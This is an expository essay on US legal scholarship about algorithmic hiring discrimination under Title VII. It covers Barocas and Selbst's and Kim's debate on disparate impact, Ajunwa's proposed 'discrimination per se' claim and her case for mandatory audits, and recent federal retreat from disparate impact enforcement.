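# Ifeoma Ajunwa and the legal scholarship on algorithmic discrimination: Barocas, Selbst and Kim

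## What Barocas, Selbst and Kim argued about data-driven hiring

Ifeoma Ajunwa is a US law professor who writes on automated hiring and the discrimination it can cause. In *Hiring by Algorithm* (2016), she and her co-authors asked how to predict and prevent that discrimination. She has since proposed reforms including a new legal claim that would shift the burden of proof to the employer.

Ajunwa's proposals belong to a debate about whether Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 can cover employers who reject applicants because of a statistical pattern. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst (2014) doubted that it can in *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, the final version of which appeared in the California Law Review in 2016. Pauline Kim (2017) replied in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that it can, if courts stop applying the old tests mechanically. Both articles deal with data mining, in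 which software searches past records for features that distinguish good employees from the rest and then scores new applicants on those features.

### Title VII's two claims

The statute is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Courts recognize two kinds of claim under it. The first, disparate treatment, is intentional discrimination, and the plaintiff must prove the motive. Usually the plaintiff starts with a prima facie case (enough initial proof to require the employer to respond). The employer then offers a legitimate reason for the decision, and the plaintiff tries to show that the reason is a pretext.

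An employer can be liable for disparate impact without intending to discriminate. The Supreme Court first recognized such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a written test. The Court held that an employer could not keep such barriers, even with innocent intentions, unless they were demonstrably related to success in the job. Congress wrote disparate impact claims into Title VII in 1991, after the Court's 1989 decision in *Wards Cove* made them harder to win.

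A disparate impact case has three steps. First, the plaintiff shows that a practice disadvantages a protected group. Federal agencies have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough measure of this, treating a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. When New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, 25 of 43 white candidates for lieutenant passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%). The Black candidates' pass rate was about 54% of the white candidates' rate, well below the 80% threshold.

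The employer can then plead business necessity by proving that the practice is job related and consistent with the needs of the business. Even if this defense succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would also serve its legitimate interest. It is unclear how good the alternative has to be. As Kim observes, Congress in 1991 simply referred back to the law as it stood the day before *Wards Cove*, when courts also disagreed about the question.

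### How a model comes to discriminate

Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, took the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, through the data mining process step by step. Problems can start with the target variable, the outcome that the software learns to predict. Employers can't measure directly whether someone is a "good employee", so somebody has to choose a measurable substitute such as sales, production time or length of service. Reasonable people will disagree about which to use, and each choice can affect protected groups differently. An employer who chooses sales, for instance, will undervalue an applicant whose strengths are leadership and collaboration.

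Training data, the past examples from which the software learns, can also introduce discrimination. If a company has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model that learns from those decisions will reject them too. The legal scholar James Grimmelmann described a real case in *Discrimination by Database*, a 2014 review for Jotwell. St. George's Hospital trained a program to copy its staff's evaluations of medical school applicants, and the program matched them with 90% to 95% fidelity, reproducing their racism and sexism. The data can mislead even when no individual record reflects prejudice. If a firm's successful employees include only a few older people, whose backgrounds differ from those of their younger colleagues, the software will mostly learn the traits of successful younger employees.

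Feature selection means choosing which details about each person the model uses. Barocas and Selbst gave the example of the reputation of an applicant's university, which may reveal little about job skills. Members of some protected groups graduate from famous universities at lower rates, so a model based only on this credential is wrong about them more often than about others. More detailed information would help, but it costs money, while the credential is free.

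Proxy variables, neutral-looking data points that correlate with a protected trait, are harder to deal with because a model that uses them may be perfectly accurate. Evolv, which built tools to predict staff turnover, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors of who would quit. In a segregated city, that distance also correlates with race. Evolv dropped the factor for this reason, but other companies kept using it.

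The last item on the list is deliberate masking, or using data to hide intentional discrimination. Kim gives the example of an employer who wants to avoid applicants with costly medical risks. The employer could infer those risks from behavioral data and screen people out without asking a medical question. Barocas and Selbst worried least about masking because they thought intentional discrimination was already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive way of hiding it.

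### Why a predictive model tends to pass

Masking is disparate treatment, at least in principle. For everything else on the list, a plaintiff would have to claim disparate impact, and Barocas and Selbst expected most such cases to fail at the second step. A court would first ask whether the trait the employer is looking for matters to the job. An employer could hardly justify rejecting someone over a hint of a criminal record if criminal history has nothing to do with the position. But if the trait does matter, the court would then ask only whether the model predicts it, which is what data mining is designed to do. The EEOC's Uniform Guidelines on Employment Selection Procedures, the federal rules on validating hiring tests, accept a statistically significant correlation with important elements of job performance as proof of validity. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* therefore concludes that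 Title VII "would appear to bless" this use of data mining.

They sorted the offending models into those that are "too good" and those that are "not good enough". Commuting distance belongs to the first group. It predicts turnover because advantages are unevenly distributed, and the doctrine does not clearly settle how to treat an accurate predictor of a legitimate trait. Faulty models are not much easier to challenge in practice, even though repairing the model is an obvious less discriminatory alternative. A model that learned from biased evaluations will score well when its makers test it against the same evaluations. And an employer who bought the software from a vendor may be unable to repair it, so it is difficult to claim that the employer "refused" to.

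Barocas and Selbst were no more optimistic about reform. When past discrimination has shaped the records, there is often no technical way to work out what clean records would have contained. Adjusting the model's results afterwards runs into a legal obstacle, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' exam because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. The Supreme Court held that discarding them was itself disparate treatment, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for expecting to lose a disparate impact suit. People also disagree about what discrimination law is for, which is a political obstacle. Some think it forbids sorting people by race or sex at all (anticlassification), while others think it exists to undo the subordination of groups (antisubordination). Correcting an accurate model whose results are unequal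 across groups requires the second view, and Barocas and Selbst did not expect the country to settle on it.

They did not want employers to give up data mining. In their testimony, they asked the EEOC to build technical expertise and pointed out that employers can change the workplace as well as how they sort applicants. More on-the-job training or a more family-friendly workplace may change who succeeds, and therefore what the model predicts.

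### Kim's reading of the word "classify"

Kim accepted most of this diagnosis and relied on it at length. But, citing Barocas and Selbst, she complained that legal scholars who had considered a response had confined themselves to "narrowly applying existing doctrine". That criticism fits the middle of their article better than the end, where they called for a wholesale reexamination of what "discrimination" and "fairness" mean. Her main disagreement with them was that she thought the existing statute could still address the problem.

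Kim's argument starts from Section 703(a)(2) of Title VII, which lawyers usually treat as the source of disparate impact doctrine. It forbids an employer to "limit, segregate, or classify" workers in any way that would deprive or tend to deprive them of opportunities because of race, sex or another protected trait. Because a hiring algorithm classifies people, Kim reads the clause as directly forbidding what she calls classification bias, which means sorting or scoring workers in ways that worsen inequality between groups defined by those traits.

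Kim based her reading of section 703(a)(2) on the statute's text and a Supreme Court footnote. The clause concerns actions toward groups, whereas 703(a)(1) concerns decisions about a particular person. It doesn't mention business necessity or job-relatedness, which Congress put in a separate subsection in 1991 while leaving the older clause intact. In a footnote in *Wards Cove*, the Court suggested that workers could challenge segregated dormitories under 703(a)(2) without showing any disparate impact on hiring or promotion. Kim's reading is possible but hardly secure. She called the footnote ambiguous and acknowledged that the Court later traced *Griggs* to the same clause, which suggests that the clause and the disparate impact doctrine are the same. She therefore offered a fallback, under which courts would keep the doctrine and adjust it.

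Under either version, the most important change concerns business necessity. The old doctrine grew up around written tests, which psychologists designed to measure some ability and whose link to the job one could examine. A data-mined model has no theory behind it. It contains certain variables because they correlated with job performance in the data, so to ask whether it is "job related", in the sense of statistically correlated, is tautological. One study found that people who "liked" curly fries on Facebook scored higher on intelligence; an employer could cite that correlation and pass. (The test is not quite empty. As Barocas and Selbst noted, a bad enough model will fail to show the correlation. But it stops only incompetent work.)

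Kim would require the employer to prove that the model is statistically valid, meaning that no errors or gaps in the data are biasing its results, and substantively meaningful. Plaintiffs cannot find flaws themselves because vendors treat the data and the model as proprietary. Kim argues that if nobody can interpret the model, the employer should not be able to defend its effects with a correlation alone.

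She proposed three other changes:

- **Protected-class data.** Employers should keep data on race and sex, because without it no one can check a model for bias, and sometimes the model should use it. Suppose military service predicts good performance among Black workers and slightly worse performance among white workers. A model that ignores race, and learns mostly from white workers, will count service against everyone.
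- **Labor market statistics.** Plaintiffs in older cases fought over which pool of qualified workers to compare with the employer's workforce. A model's makers have already treated their training data as representative, so a disparity there should be enough for a prima facie case. A clean result on the training data should not clear the employer, since real applicants may fare differently.
- **The bottom-line defense.** In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) a written exam eliminated Black candidates disproportionately, yet the employer ended up promoting 22.9% of the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, refused to accept the final result as a defense. Kim would accept it for algorithms, partly to encourage employers to audit their tools.

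The last of these favors employers, and it is hard to reconcile with the Court's reasoning in *Teal* that Title VII protects each individual's chance to compete. Kim answered that the harm from a biased model is systemic, so it disappears when the whole process produces even outcomes across groups.

Kim thought that Barocas and Selbst had overstated the danger from *Ricci*. As she read the case, New Haven went wrong by taking something from identifiable people who had studied for an announced test, one of whom had given up a part-time job to do so. Applicants have no comparable claim to a particular algorithm, so an employer may test a model for racial effects while designing it, or stop using it once the effects appear, without discriminating against anyone. The majority opinion supports her reading, since it expressly allows employers to consider before a test how to make it fair to all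 races.

Kim was less hopeful about lawsuits as a remedy. A rejected applicant will rarely know that an algorithm was responsible. Proving the bias takes expensive experts, and a successful suit would probably bring an order to fix the model and little in damages. The EEOC could sue instead, but it was receiving nearly 100,000 charges a year and had a persistent backlog. Increasing liability might backfire, because employers who fear it may avoid checking for bias, or may abandon tools that could have exposed older biases. For these reasons she suggested looking beyond liability, to approval before use (as with drugs) or to official standards under which compliant models would be presumed legal.

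### Correlation and explanation

A shorter answer to Barocas and Selbst came in the form of a court opinion from the world of a Disney film. Grimmelmann and Westreich (2017), in *Incomprehensible Discrimination*, imagined a police department, in a city of talking animals, that hires with a data-mined model. The model's scores correlate with later job performance. Since the department adopted it, almost every new officer has been a carnivore, and nobody can explain why. Four officers stand for the whole dataset:

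| Officer | Group | Job performance | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 50 | 100 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 100 | 150 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 150 | 100 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 200 | 150 |

Officers who score 100 average 100 in performance, and those who score 150 average 150, so the model predicts performance. But it may only be detecting species. Using its initial hiring threshold of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who is the better officer.

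The fictional court rules that a correlation is not enough to establish business necessity. Once a plaintiff has shown a disparate impact, the employer must show that the scores explain performance, ideally through a causal explanation that does not depend on the protected trait. Speed over 100 meters would qualify because police officers chase suspects, but a favorite pop song would need more explanation. Grimmelmann and Westreich found a precedent in credit scoring, where a federal banking regulator said in 1997 that a variable should have an "understandable relationship" to creditworthiness.

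This rule is close to Kim's demand for a substantively meaningful model, and it needs no new reading of 703(a)(2). It does require courts to depart from the Uniform Guidelines, which the fictional court rejects to the extent that they accept statistics alone. The rule excludes models that predict accurately for the wrong reason, but that doesn't solve the whole problem. It would probably allow Evolv's commuting-distance variable, because long commutes wear people out and so have an understandable relationship to quitting. Barocas and Selbst worried most about this kind of model, whose predictions are accurate for an ordinary reason in an unequal city.

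### Disparate impact law in 2026

All of these proposals assume that disparate impact claims are viable, but the federal government has since turned against such claims. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate impact liability. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, a report for Courthouse News, writes that on June 9, 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional. In the office's view, the law covers only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

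The office also proposed to rewrite the three steps. Plaintiffs would have to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, and that an alternative would be equally effective. Hiring procedures would be presumed job related, and an employer would need to show only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful. A data-mined correlation would meet that standard almost automatically, as Barocas and Selbst had predicted it would under a stricter one. The opinion still allows liability for arbitrary practices with no plausible relation to the job, and a lawyer could try to argue that relying on the curly fries correlation is one of them.

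The EEOC has been withdrawing as well. On July 21, it voted to publish a proposal to end the reports in which employers disclose their workforce demographics. The date comes from Morrissette's (2026) *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*, an appeal for public objections. In October, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal histories, Colvin (2026) reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that by then it had also sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. Losing them would both hurt and help plaintiffs, because they also let employers validate a model by correlation. The law firm Littler (2026) counted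 about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year to September 2026, part of a general decline.

Title VII still includes disparate impact under the 1991 amendments, an Office of Legal Counsel opinion does not bind judges, and a private plaintiff can still sue after going through the EEOC's administrative process. But employers can now use the office's constitutional argument. In 2017 Kim was confident that the doctrine would survive such a challenge, which now looks less certain. Applicants who sue still face the costs she described, and the EEOC is much less likely to step in.

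## Discrimination per se: Ajunwa's proposal to shift the burden of proof

Barocas, Selbst and Kim focused mostly on the employer's defense. Ajunwa worries about an earlier stage, because an applicant rejected by software can seldom gather the proof that would require the employer to defend itself at all. To address this, Ajunwa (2020) proposed a third claim under Title VII, called discrimination per se, in *The Paradox of Automation as Anti-Bias Intervention*.

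### Why she calls biased software a legal problem

Ajunwa thinks it is a mistake to treat algorithmic bias as a technical problem. In her view, bias enters hiring largely because American courts defer to employers, who may reject people for reasons as vague as poor "cultural fit". In a 2016 survey she cites, 60% of recruiters rated culture fit as highly important, compared with 19% for grades. Software can turn this vague preference into a fixed rule. In her 2023 statement to the EEOC, *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, she described a lawyer who audited a hiring system and learned that the two variables that mattered most were the name Jared and having played high school lacrosse.

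One of her examples of deference is *Natay v. Murray School District* (2005). Natay was the only Native American among 47 newly hired provisional teachers, and the only one whose contract the district did not renew. Her principal had told her that she was "geographically, racially, culturally, and socially out of place". She lost because she could not show that the superintendent, who made the final decision, had a discriminatory reason or had merely rubber-stamped the principal's prejudice. The case involved no software, so it is better evidence for Ajunwa's claim that courts defer to employers than for her claim about where algorithmic bias comes from. A model that learns from lopsided records will be biased under any rule of proof, but the law affects whether the employer has a reason to look for the bias.

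Ajunwa thinks law-and-technology scholarship in general concentrates too much on technical definitions of fairness and on keeping race and sex out of a model's inputs, when a model can pass such tests and still disadvantage a protected group through proxy variables. Her example of this approach is *Accountable Algorithms*, which Barocas wrote with six others. But in the same footnote she calls Barocas and Selbst's own article a "notable exception", and elsewhere she cites it to support her point about proxies. She lists Kim among the few legal scholars who had studied algorithms and inequality in the labor market. She does not discuss Kim's reading of section 703(a)(2) when she sets out discrimination per se, so any disagreement between them is the reader's inference.

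Four years earlier, Ajunwa had backed a technical fix herself. In *Hiring by Algorithm*, she and three computer scientists found that an algorithm could predict protected traits with high accuracy from data that looked neutral. They showed how to alter the data so that any algorithm trained on it would make non-discriminatory decisions, and argued that the law should require this. This avoids the difficulty in *Ricci* because the data is altered before the employer has decided about anyone, so nobody loses a result they have already earned.

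They expected employers to reply that repaired data makes predictions less accurate, and they did find evidence of such a trade-off. But on one dataset, where past decisions had failed the four-fifths rule, they removed the disparity and kept essentially the same accuracy. One dataset is weak support for a legal mandate. The 2020 article has the same entry number as this paper in SSRN, an online archive of working papers, so the article probably began as a revision of the paper. It does not propose data repair, and it criticizes "techno-solutionist" approaches.

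### From poison labels to hiring software

Discrimination per se borrows from negligence per se, a rule of tort law. In an ordinary negligence case, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute establishes carelessness, provided the legislature meant the statute to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of harm. Ajunwa takes the rule from *Osborne v. McMasters* (1889), in which a Minnesota drugstore clerk sold a customer a deadly poison without the warning label that a state statute required, and the customer swallowed it and died. Because the statute already set the standard of care, the court had no "serious doubt of defendant's liability".

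One of the two triggers Ajunwa described for her version is an egregious practice. A plaintiff would point to some feature of the hiring process, such as a proxy variable that harms or could harm a protected group, and argue that it is bad enough to amount to discrimination per se. If the court agreed, the employer would have to prove that the practice was non-discriminatory. Ajunwa set no test for "egregious" and left the courts to develop one case by case. In her 2023 testimony, she specified that the employer would use the statistical results of its audits to show that the feature has no disparate impact.

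The other trigger is a failure to audit and correct the software. Ajunwa developed the duty to do so further in *An Auditing Imperative for Automated Hiring Systems* (2021). The abstract of the 2020 article says that this failure "should" serve as prima facie evidence of discriminatory intent, while her abstract in her university's repository says "could". The body of the article is more cautious. It says a court could infer intent "if self-audits or external audits of hiring algorithms become mandated by law", and only when the employer "willfully neglects" them. Ajunwa repeated the condition to a House committee in *Prepared Testimony of Professor Ifeoma Ajunwa* (2020).

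The egregious-practice trigger changes who has to prove a disparity, and the audit trigger changes what counts as proof of motive. The difference matters because Title VII does not let an employer plead business necessity against a claim of intentional discrimination, and federal law reserves compensatory and punitive damages for intentional cases. Ajunwa does not settle which rules would govern her third claim. She remarks that employers can still establish business necessity fairly easily, which may mean she would allow the defense.

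### What a rejected applicant would have to prove

Suppose a woman applies for a part-time job at a large retailer. She tells the hiring platform that she can't work evenings because of her children, and it rejects her within minutes. Ajunwa and a co-author found a similar barrier in a field experiment, where a major retailer's platform would not accept an application for a part-time job unless the applicant claimed unlimited availability.

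Suppose also that 1,000 women and 1,000 men applied, that the software passed 600 of the women and 800 of the men, and that managers then hired a tenth of those who passed in each group. The employer would have hired 60 women and 80 men, or 6% of the women who applied and 8% of the men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the four-fifths rule. But as Ajunwa told the committee, the records of applicants whom the algorithm screens out are typically lost. In the remaining records, the hiring rate is 10% for both women and men.

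The applicant has access to none of these figures. What she would have to prove depends on the theory:

| Theory | What she must show | What the employer must then show |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary disparate impact | A particular practice disadvantages women, with statistics to prove it | The practice is job related and consistent with business necessity |
| Kim's reading | The model's classifications disadvantage women; a disparity in the training data is enough | The model is statistically valid and substantively meaningful |
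| Discrimination per se (egregious practice) | The availability question is a proxy for sex, and using it is egregious | Audit statistics reveal no disparate impact |
| Discrimination per se (failure to audit) | The law required an audit and the employer willfully neglected it | It did not intend to discriminate |

Under the ordinary doctrine she would probably fail at the start. She could demand the employer's records once her case was under way, but the useful ones are gone. Kim's approach would also let her look at the training data, though she would still have to obtain it. The employer might also pass Kim's stricter test, since a shop needs people who can work evenings.

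Under discrimination per se, she would not have to produce the numbers. She could rely on the question she saw on the screen and the fact that women are more likely than men to be caregivers. An employer that had deleted its records would have no evidence to rebut her claim, so employers would have a strong reason to keep them.

The proposal is less useful to an applicant who doesn't know what lowered her score. This woman can object to the availability question because she had to answer it. Someone whom a model marked down for not playing lacrosse would not know which feature to challenge, and it took an auditor to discover that the model used lacrosse. OnLabor's *Litigation Can Help Curb Algorithmic Discrimination in Hiring* treats the proposal as a way to make such cases easier to plead, and it also assumes that the applicant knows an automated system analyzed her information.

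Ajunwa offers a partial answer elsewhere in the article, where she argues that some hiring platforms qualify as consumer reporting agencies under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which would let applicants demand the information in their files. An applicant could then see what information the platform held about her, but not how the model weighed it.

### Objections to the proposal

Ajunwa raised two objections herself: courts would have no clear standard for applying the doctrine, and it might burden employers too heavily. She replied to the first that any new doctrine needs time to develop and that judges still argue over the old ones. This is true but awkward for her, because she also complains that courts cannot agree on which statistics prove a disparate impact. Plaintiffs might find the new threshold just as unpredictable. Her example adds to the difficulty because it includes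 proxies that merely have the "potential" to cause harm. Many useful variables correlate at least slightly with race or sex, so many models would fall under the doctrine unless it had some limit.

Ajunwa responded to the concern about the burden on employers by arguing that they use automated hiring to save money, and that checking software is no heavier a duty than supervising human managers. But supervising managers does not normally involve a statistical audit of each one's decisions, so she would be requiring a new kind of supervision. She makes a better argument in her introduction, that a prejudiced manager can do only limited damage, while one algorithm may sort thousands of résumés.

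Few scholars seem to have criticized discrimination per se by name. Michael Selmi (2022), whose earlier call to update employment discrimination law Ajunwa had quoted with approval, made a general argument that also applies to her proposal. He thought that algorithms were likely to discriminate less than people do, and that disparate impact law was adequate to deal with them, even when they were black boxes. Ajunwa had already declined to base her case on whether algorithms discriminate less than people. She wrote that settling that question would take long-term studies in several industries, and that the law should be able to correct biased software either way. She is right about that, but it doesn't answer Selmi's claim that existing law is adequate, which is hard to accept in the case of an applicant who cannot get the data.

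The law may be able to impose a duty of care without a third claim. Upturn's *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* argues that a model is not "necessary" if a reasonable search would find an equally accurate one with a smaller disparate effect, and that the law should therefore require companies to search. This requirement would fit within the existing doctrine, but it would help the retail applicant only after she had shown a disparity.

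### Whether negligence can stand for intent

An employer who never checks its software may be careless but lack the motive that disparate treatment requires. Scholars were proposing ways around this requirement long before Ajunwa. She cites David Oppenheimer's *Negligent Discrimination* from 1993 and relies on Richard Thompson Ford, who argued in *Bias in the air* that a limited duty to make employment decisions for good cause would accomplish Title VII's goals.

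She says she is building on the law professor Stephanie Bornstein's *Reckless Discrimination* (2017). On Ajunwa's account, Bornstein would hold an employer liable for intentional discrimination if it knows about the risk of implicit bias, has evidence that such bias may affect its decisions, and doesn't try to prevent it. Recklessness is easier than negligence to treat as a kind of intent, because a reckless person knows of the risk and goes ahead anyway. Ajunwa requires that the employer "willfully" neglect its audit, so her proposal is closer to Bornstein's than the word "negligence" suggests.

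Bornstein and Ajunwa disagree about the technology, however. Bornstein counts hiring algorithms among the affordable tools that leave an employer with little excuse for tolerating bias. Ajunwa doubts that the studies behind this optimism are rigorous, given how new the platforms are. Bornstein might consider an employer conscientious for buying screening software even if it never tested the software, while Ajunwa might consider that employer culpable. According to Ajunwa, Bornstein argued in *Antidiscriminatory Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination law should also aim to prevent stereotyping and that algorithmic discrimination can be intentional. A plaintiff could argue intent without showing that the employer skipped an audit.

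Accepting either theory would be a considerable step for courts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case about screening software, the court dismissed the intentional discrimination claim because the applicant had not plausibly alleged that the vendor intended its tools to discriminate, according to Law and the Workplace's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2024). Borrowing from tort law can also hurt plaintiffs. In *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), the Supreme Court relied on ordinary tort principles of causation when it made retaliation under Title VII harder to prove.

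### Who could create a third claim

Ajunwa has not settled on who should create the claim. In the article she leaves its standard to case law. In 2023 she asked the EEOC to consider adding the claim, though Title VII authorizes the agency to issue only procedural regulations. Kwan (2024), reviewing Ajunwa's 2023 book *The Quantified Worker*, describes her as proposing a change to Title VII itself, which Congress would have to make.

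The best precedent for letting judges shift the burden of proof is *Griggs*, where the Supreme Court recognized disparate impact liability before Congress wrote it into Title VII. But the statute now requires the plaintiff to demonstrate that a "particular employment practice" causes a disparate impact. If a judge let the plaintiff skip that step because a practice seemed egregious, she would win a disparate impact case without the proof that Congress prescribed.

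The audit trigger has a better chance, because judges themselves devised the burden-shifting rules for disparate treatment. The obstacle is *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), which Ajunwa criticizes. The trial court found that the employer had given false reasons for firing a Black correctional officer, but still ruled against him because he had not proved that the motive was racial rather than personal. The Supreme Court approved, and said that the burden of persuasion stays with the plaintiff throughout. A court following *Hicks* could treat a willful failure to audit as evidence of intent, but it could not shift the burden "entirely", as Ajunwa proposes. Even treating the failure as evidence might help plaintiffs now that the Justice Department has turned against disparate impact claims.

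The full proposal therefore needs Congress. Eisenstadt, in *Intent and Liability in Employment Discrimination*, proposed a related amendment to Title VII, with grades of intent modeled on criminal law and matching grades of liability. The paper also observes that more than two decades of scholarship on unconscious bias had produced relatively little change in the statutes or in how judges read them, which is a discouraging precedent. Kumar (2024), in *Ajunwa's The Quantified Worker*, another review of the book, doubted that governments and companies have the political will for Ajunwa's reforms. Ajunwa keeps the proposal in the book, calling again for "the adoption of the proposed discrimination per se cause of action" in a passage that Kumar quotes. Neither reviewer mentions any revision to the proposal.

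### The analogy without an audit law

Negligence per se depends on a statute that imposes a specific duty, as Minnesota's did when it required a label on the bottle. Title VII's ban on discrimination can't serve as that statute, because to show that the employer broke it, the applicant would have to prove discrimination, which she could not do in the first place. A law requiring audits would impose such a duty, so the condition in the body of Ajunwa's article is essential to her argument. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a federal bill on automated decisions, was still in committee when Kwan reviewed the book. The rule in *Osborne* also covers municipal ordinances, so a city's audit law might be enough, but then a federal claim would exist only in some cities.

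Another of Ajunwa's cases, *Mikula v. Tailors* (1970), suggests a way around the problem. A visitor to an Ohio business fell after stepping into a snow-covered hole in its parking lot. Ajunwa offers the case as an example of negligence per se, but the passage she quotes relies on what an owner should know "in the exercise of reasonable care". That is ordinary negligence, which needs no special statute and could support a duty to look for bias in software that only the employer can inspect. But the applicant would then have to argue about how much care is reasonable, which negligence per se is supposed to avoid.

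Even if a law required audits, it would be hard to prove that skipping one harmed an applicant. The software must have been biased and the audit must have been one that would have led the employer to correct it, and the employer holds the data that could show this. The version of the proposal that Ajunwa gave the EEOC in 2023 handles this problem better because the audit serves as the employer's defense. An employer that never ran one has no statistics to offer, whether or not a law required the audit. The defense depends on the quality of the audit, and Ajunwa asked the EEOC to require outside auditors because she did not think internal audits were enough.

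## Mandatory audits: Ajunwa's case and the evidence from New York City

The audits that Ajunwa's third claim depends on would achieve little if employers could not legally act on the results. *Accountable Algorithms* suggested, as Barocas and Selbst had, that *Ricci*, the New Haven firefighters' case, might stop an employer from correcting a hiring model already in use. Kim (2017) answered in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the law permits employers both to audit a model and to correct it.

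### From permission to duty

Kim used "audit" mainly to mean comparing a model's results across groups. She thought this necessary because the cause of bias often lies outside the code. *Accountable Algorithms* had suggested hiring a few low-scoring applicants at random to see whether the model had underrated them. Kim replied that if a prejudiced supervisor evaluates those hires, the model may learn the same prejudice again.

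Kim imagined an employer whose software picks the top 10% of applicants to a call center. After several months the employer discovers that the software disproportionately rejects racial minorities, and changes it. She argued that *Ricci* does not forbid this because future applicants have no claim to a particular algorithm, a point she had made in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), a white officer with the top score on an old promotion exam sued after the city adopted a new one. He lost, and the federal appeals court said the result would be the same even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced scores. The case involved no software, but Kim saw no reason to treat a revised algorithm differently.

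In *An Auditing Imperative*, Ajunwa builds on Kim's essay and goes further, arguing that "the spirit of antidiscrimination law requires" audits. She has to appeal to the law's spirit because Title VII doesn't mention audits. Kim could rely on decided cases, but Ajunwa's argument needs a duty of care that the statute doesn't state, so she constructs one from the work of several legal scholars.

David Oppenheimer compared employment discrimination to negligence. Employers must already provide a safe workplace and protect workers from unfit colleagues, and he thought they could likewise be responsible for failing to prevent discrimination. The EEOC's rule on sexual harassment by outsiders supports him, since an employer may be liable if it "knows or should have known" and does nothing. Noah Zatz discussed a case of this kind, *Dunn v. Washington County Hospital* (2005), in which an employee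 said the hospital had ignored her complaint about harassment by an independent contractor. The court held that the source of the inequality did not matter, only how the employer handled it. Richard Thompson Ford argued that the law already imposes a duty of care but leaves it largely undefined, and that refining it would be more useful than further argument about intent. Ajunwa defines part of that duty by requiring employers that use hiring software to audit it regularly.

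The harassment cases only partly support this. The employee in *Dunn* had complained, so the hospital knew about the problem. A rejected applicant seldom knows enough to complain, and Ajunwa would require the employer to look for bias without waiting for a complaint. The "should have known" standard might cover this, now that the risk of biased software is common knowledge, but only on a broad reading. Ajunwa also reports a warning from Charles Sullivan, who thought the Supreme Court had added to the plaintiff's burden when it brought tort law's idea of intent into *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011). Her argument is more convincing as a case for new legislation than as an account of what Title VII already requires.

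### What Ajunwa would require

Ajunwa wants audits to supply the kind of evidence that the plaintiffs in two failed lawsuits lacked. Warren Gladden, a Black applicant to NASA, claimed that its résumé software had discriminated against him. NASA testified that the software did not consider race, sex or age, and the court dismissed the case for lack of evidence. The testimony did not rule out proxy variables, but Gladden had no figures to show that they affected the results. Alireza Vazirabadi sued Denver Health after stating on its online form that he was over forty and spoke Farsi, and the court found that his claims rested "solely on conjecture".

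Ajunwa would require large employers to check their own hiring results regularly for disparate impact, much as banks conduct internal audits. Employers often lack the data to do so, because applicants can decline to state their race or sex. She would therefore bring back an electronic version of the "tear-off sheet" from paper applications. Every applicant would have to provide demographic information, and the software would hide it from decision-makers until they had made their decision. Employers would also have to keep records of rejected and unfinished applications for a fixed period, then delete them.

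Unfinished applications can change the result of an audit. Suppose that 1,000 men apply and 200 of them advance, a rate of 20%. Of 800 women who complete the form, 136 advance, or 17%. The women's rate is 0.85 of the men's, which passes the four-fifths rule. Now suppose that the form blocked another 200 women, perhaps because they could not work evenings, and no men. Of the 1,000 women who tried to apply, 13.6% advanced. The ratio falls to 0.68, which fails. An auditor who saw only the completed forms would find nothing wrong. (An employer would probably dispute the second figure, on the ground that someone who never submitted an application isn't an applicant, or that some of the women simply changed their minds.)

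Ajunwa also wants outside audits. Teams of lawyers and software engineers or data scientists would examine the algorithms periodically and promise to protect trade secrets. Employers that passed could display a Fair Automated Hiring Mark in their job advertisements. She modeled this certification partly on LEED, which certifies environmentally friendly buildings.

A government certifier would make the rules uniform, but Ajunwa worried that industry would capture it or that a new administration would change its direction. Her example was an Obama-era rule on reporting pay by race and sex, which the EEOC's acting chair suspended in 2017. The agency has since retreated from disparate impact, which makes her worry look justified. Yet in 2023 Ajunwa suggested that the EEOC conduct the external audits or certify the firms that would.

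Private certifiers depend on fees from the companies they judge. Ajunwa expected applicants to expose a misleading mark, which is optimistic when they can't see how the software works. She also argued that private certifiers are harder to capture because employers use them voluntarily, but elsewhere in the article she calls for mandatory external audits. She discusses at length an audit that shows the risk of relying on private auditors. HireVue, a video interviewing company, announced in January 2021 that an outside firm had audited its system, but the audit covered only ready-made assessments for early-career candidates, not the custom ones HireVue builds for clients. Ajunwa concluded that auditors need common standards, and perhaps that a government agency should do the audits instead.

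The last part of her scheme is collective bargaining, in which unions would negotiate over which data the software may use and whether employers may keep or trade applicants' profiles. She wants to prevent "algorithmic blackballing", in which an old profile follows someone from one application to the next. She acknowledges that unions usually bargain for existing employees rather than applicants.

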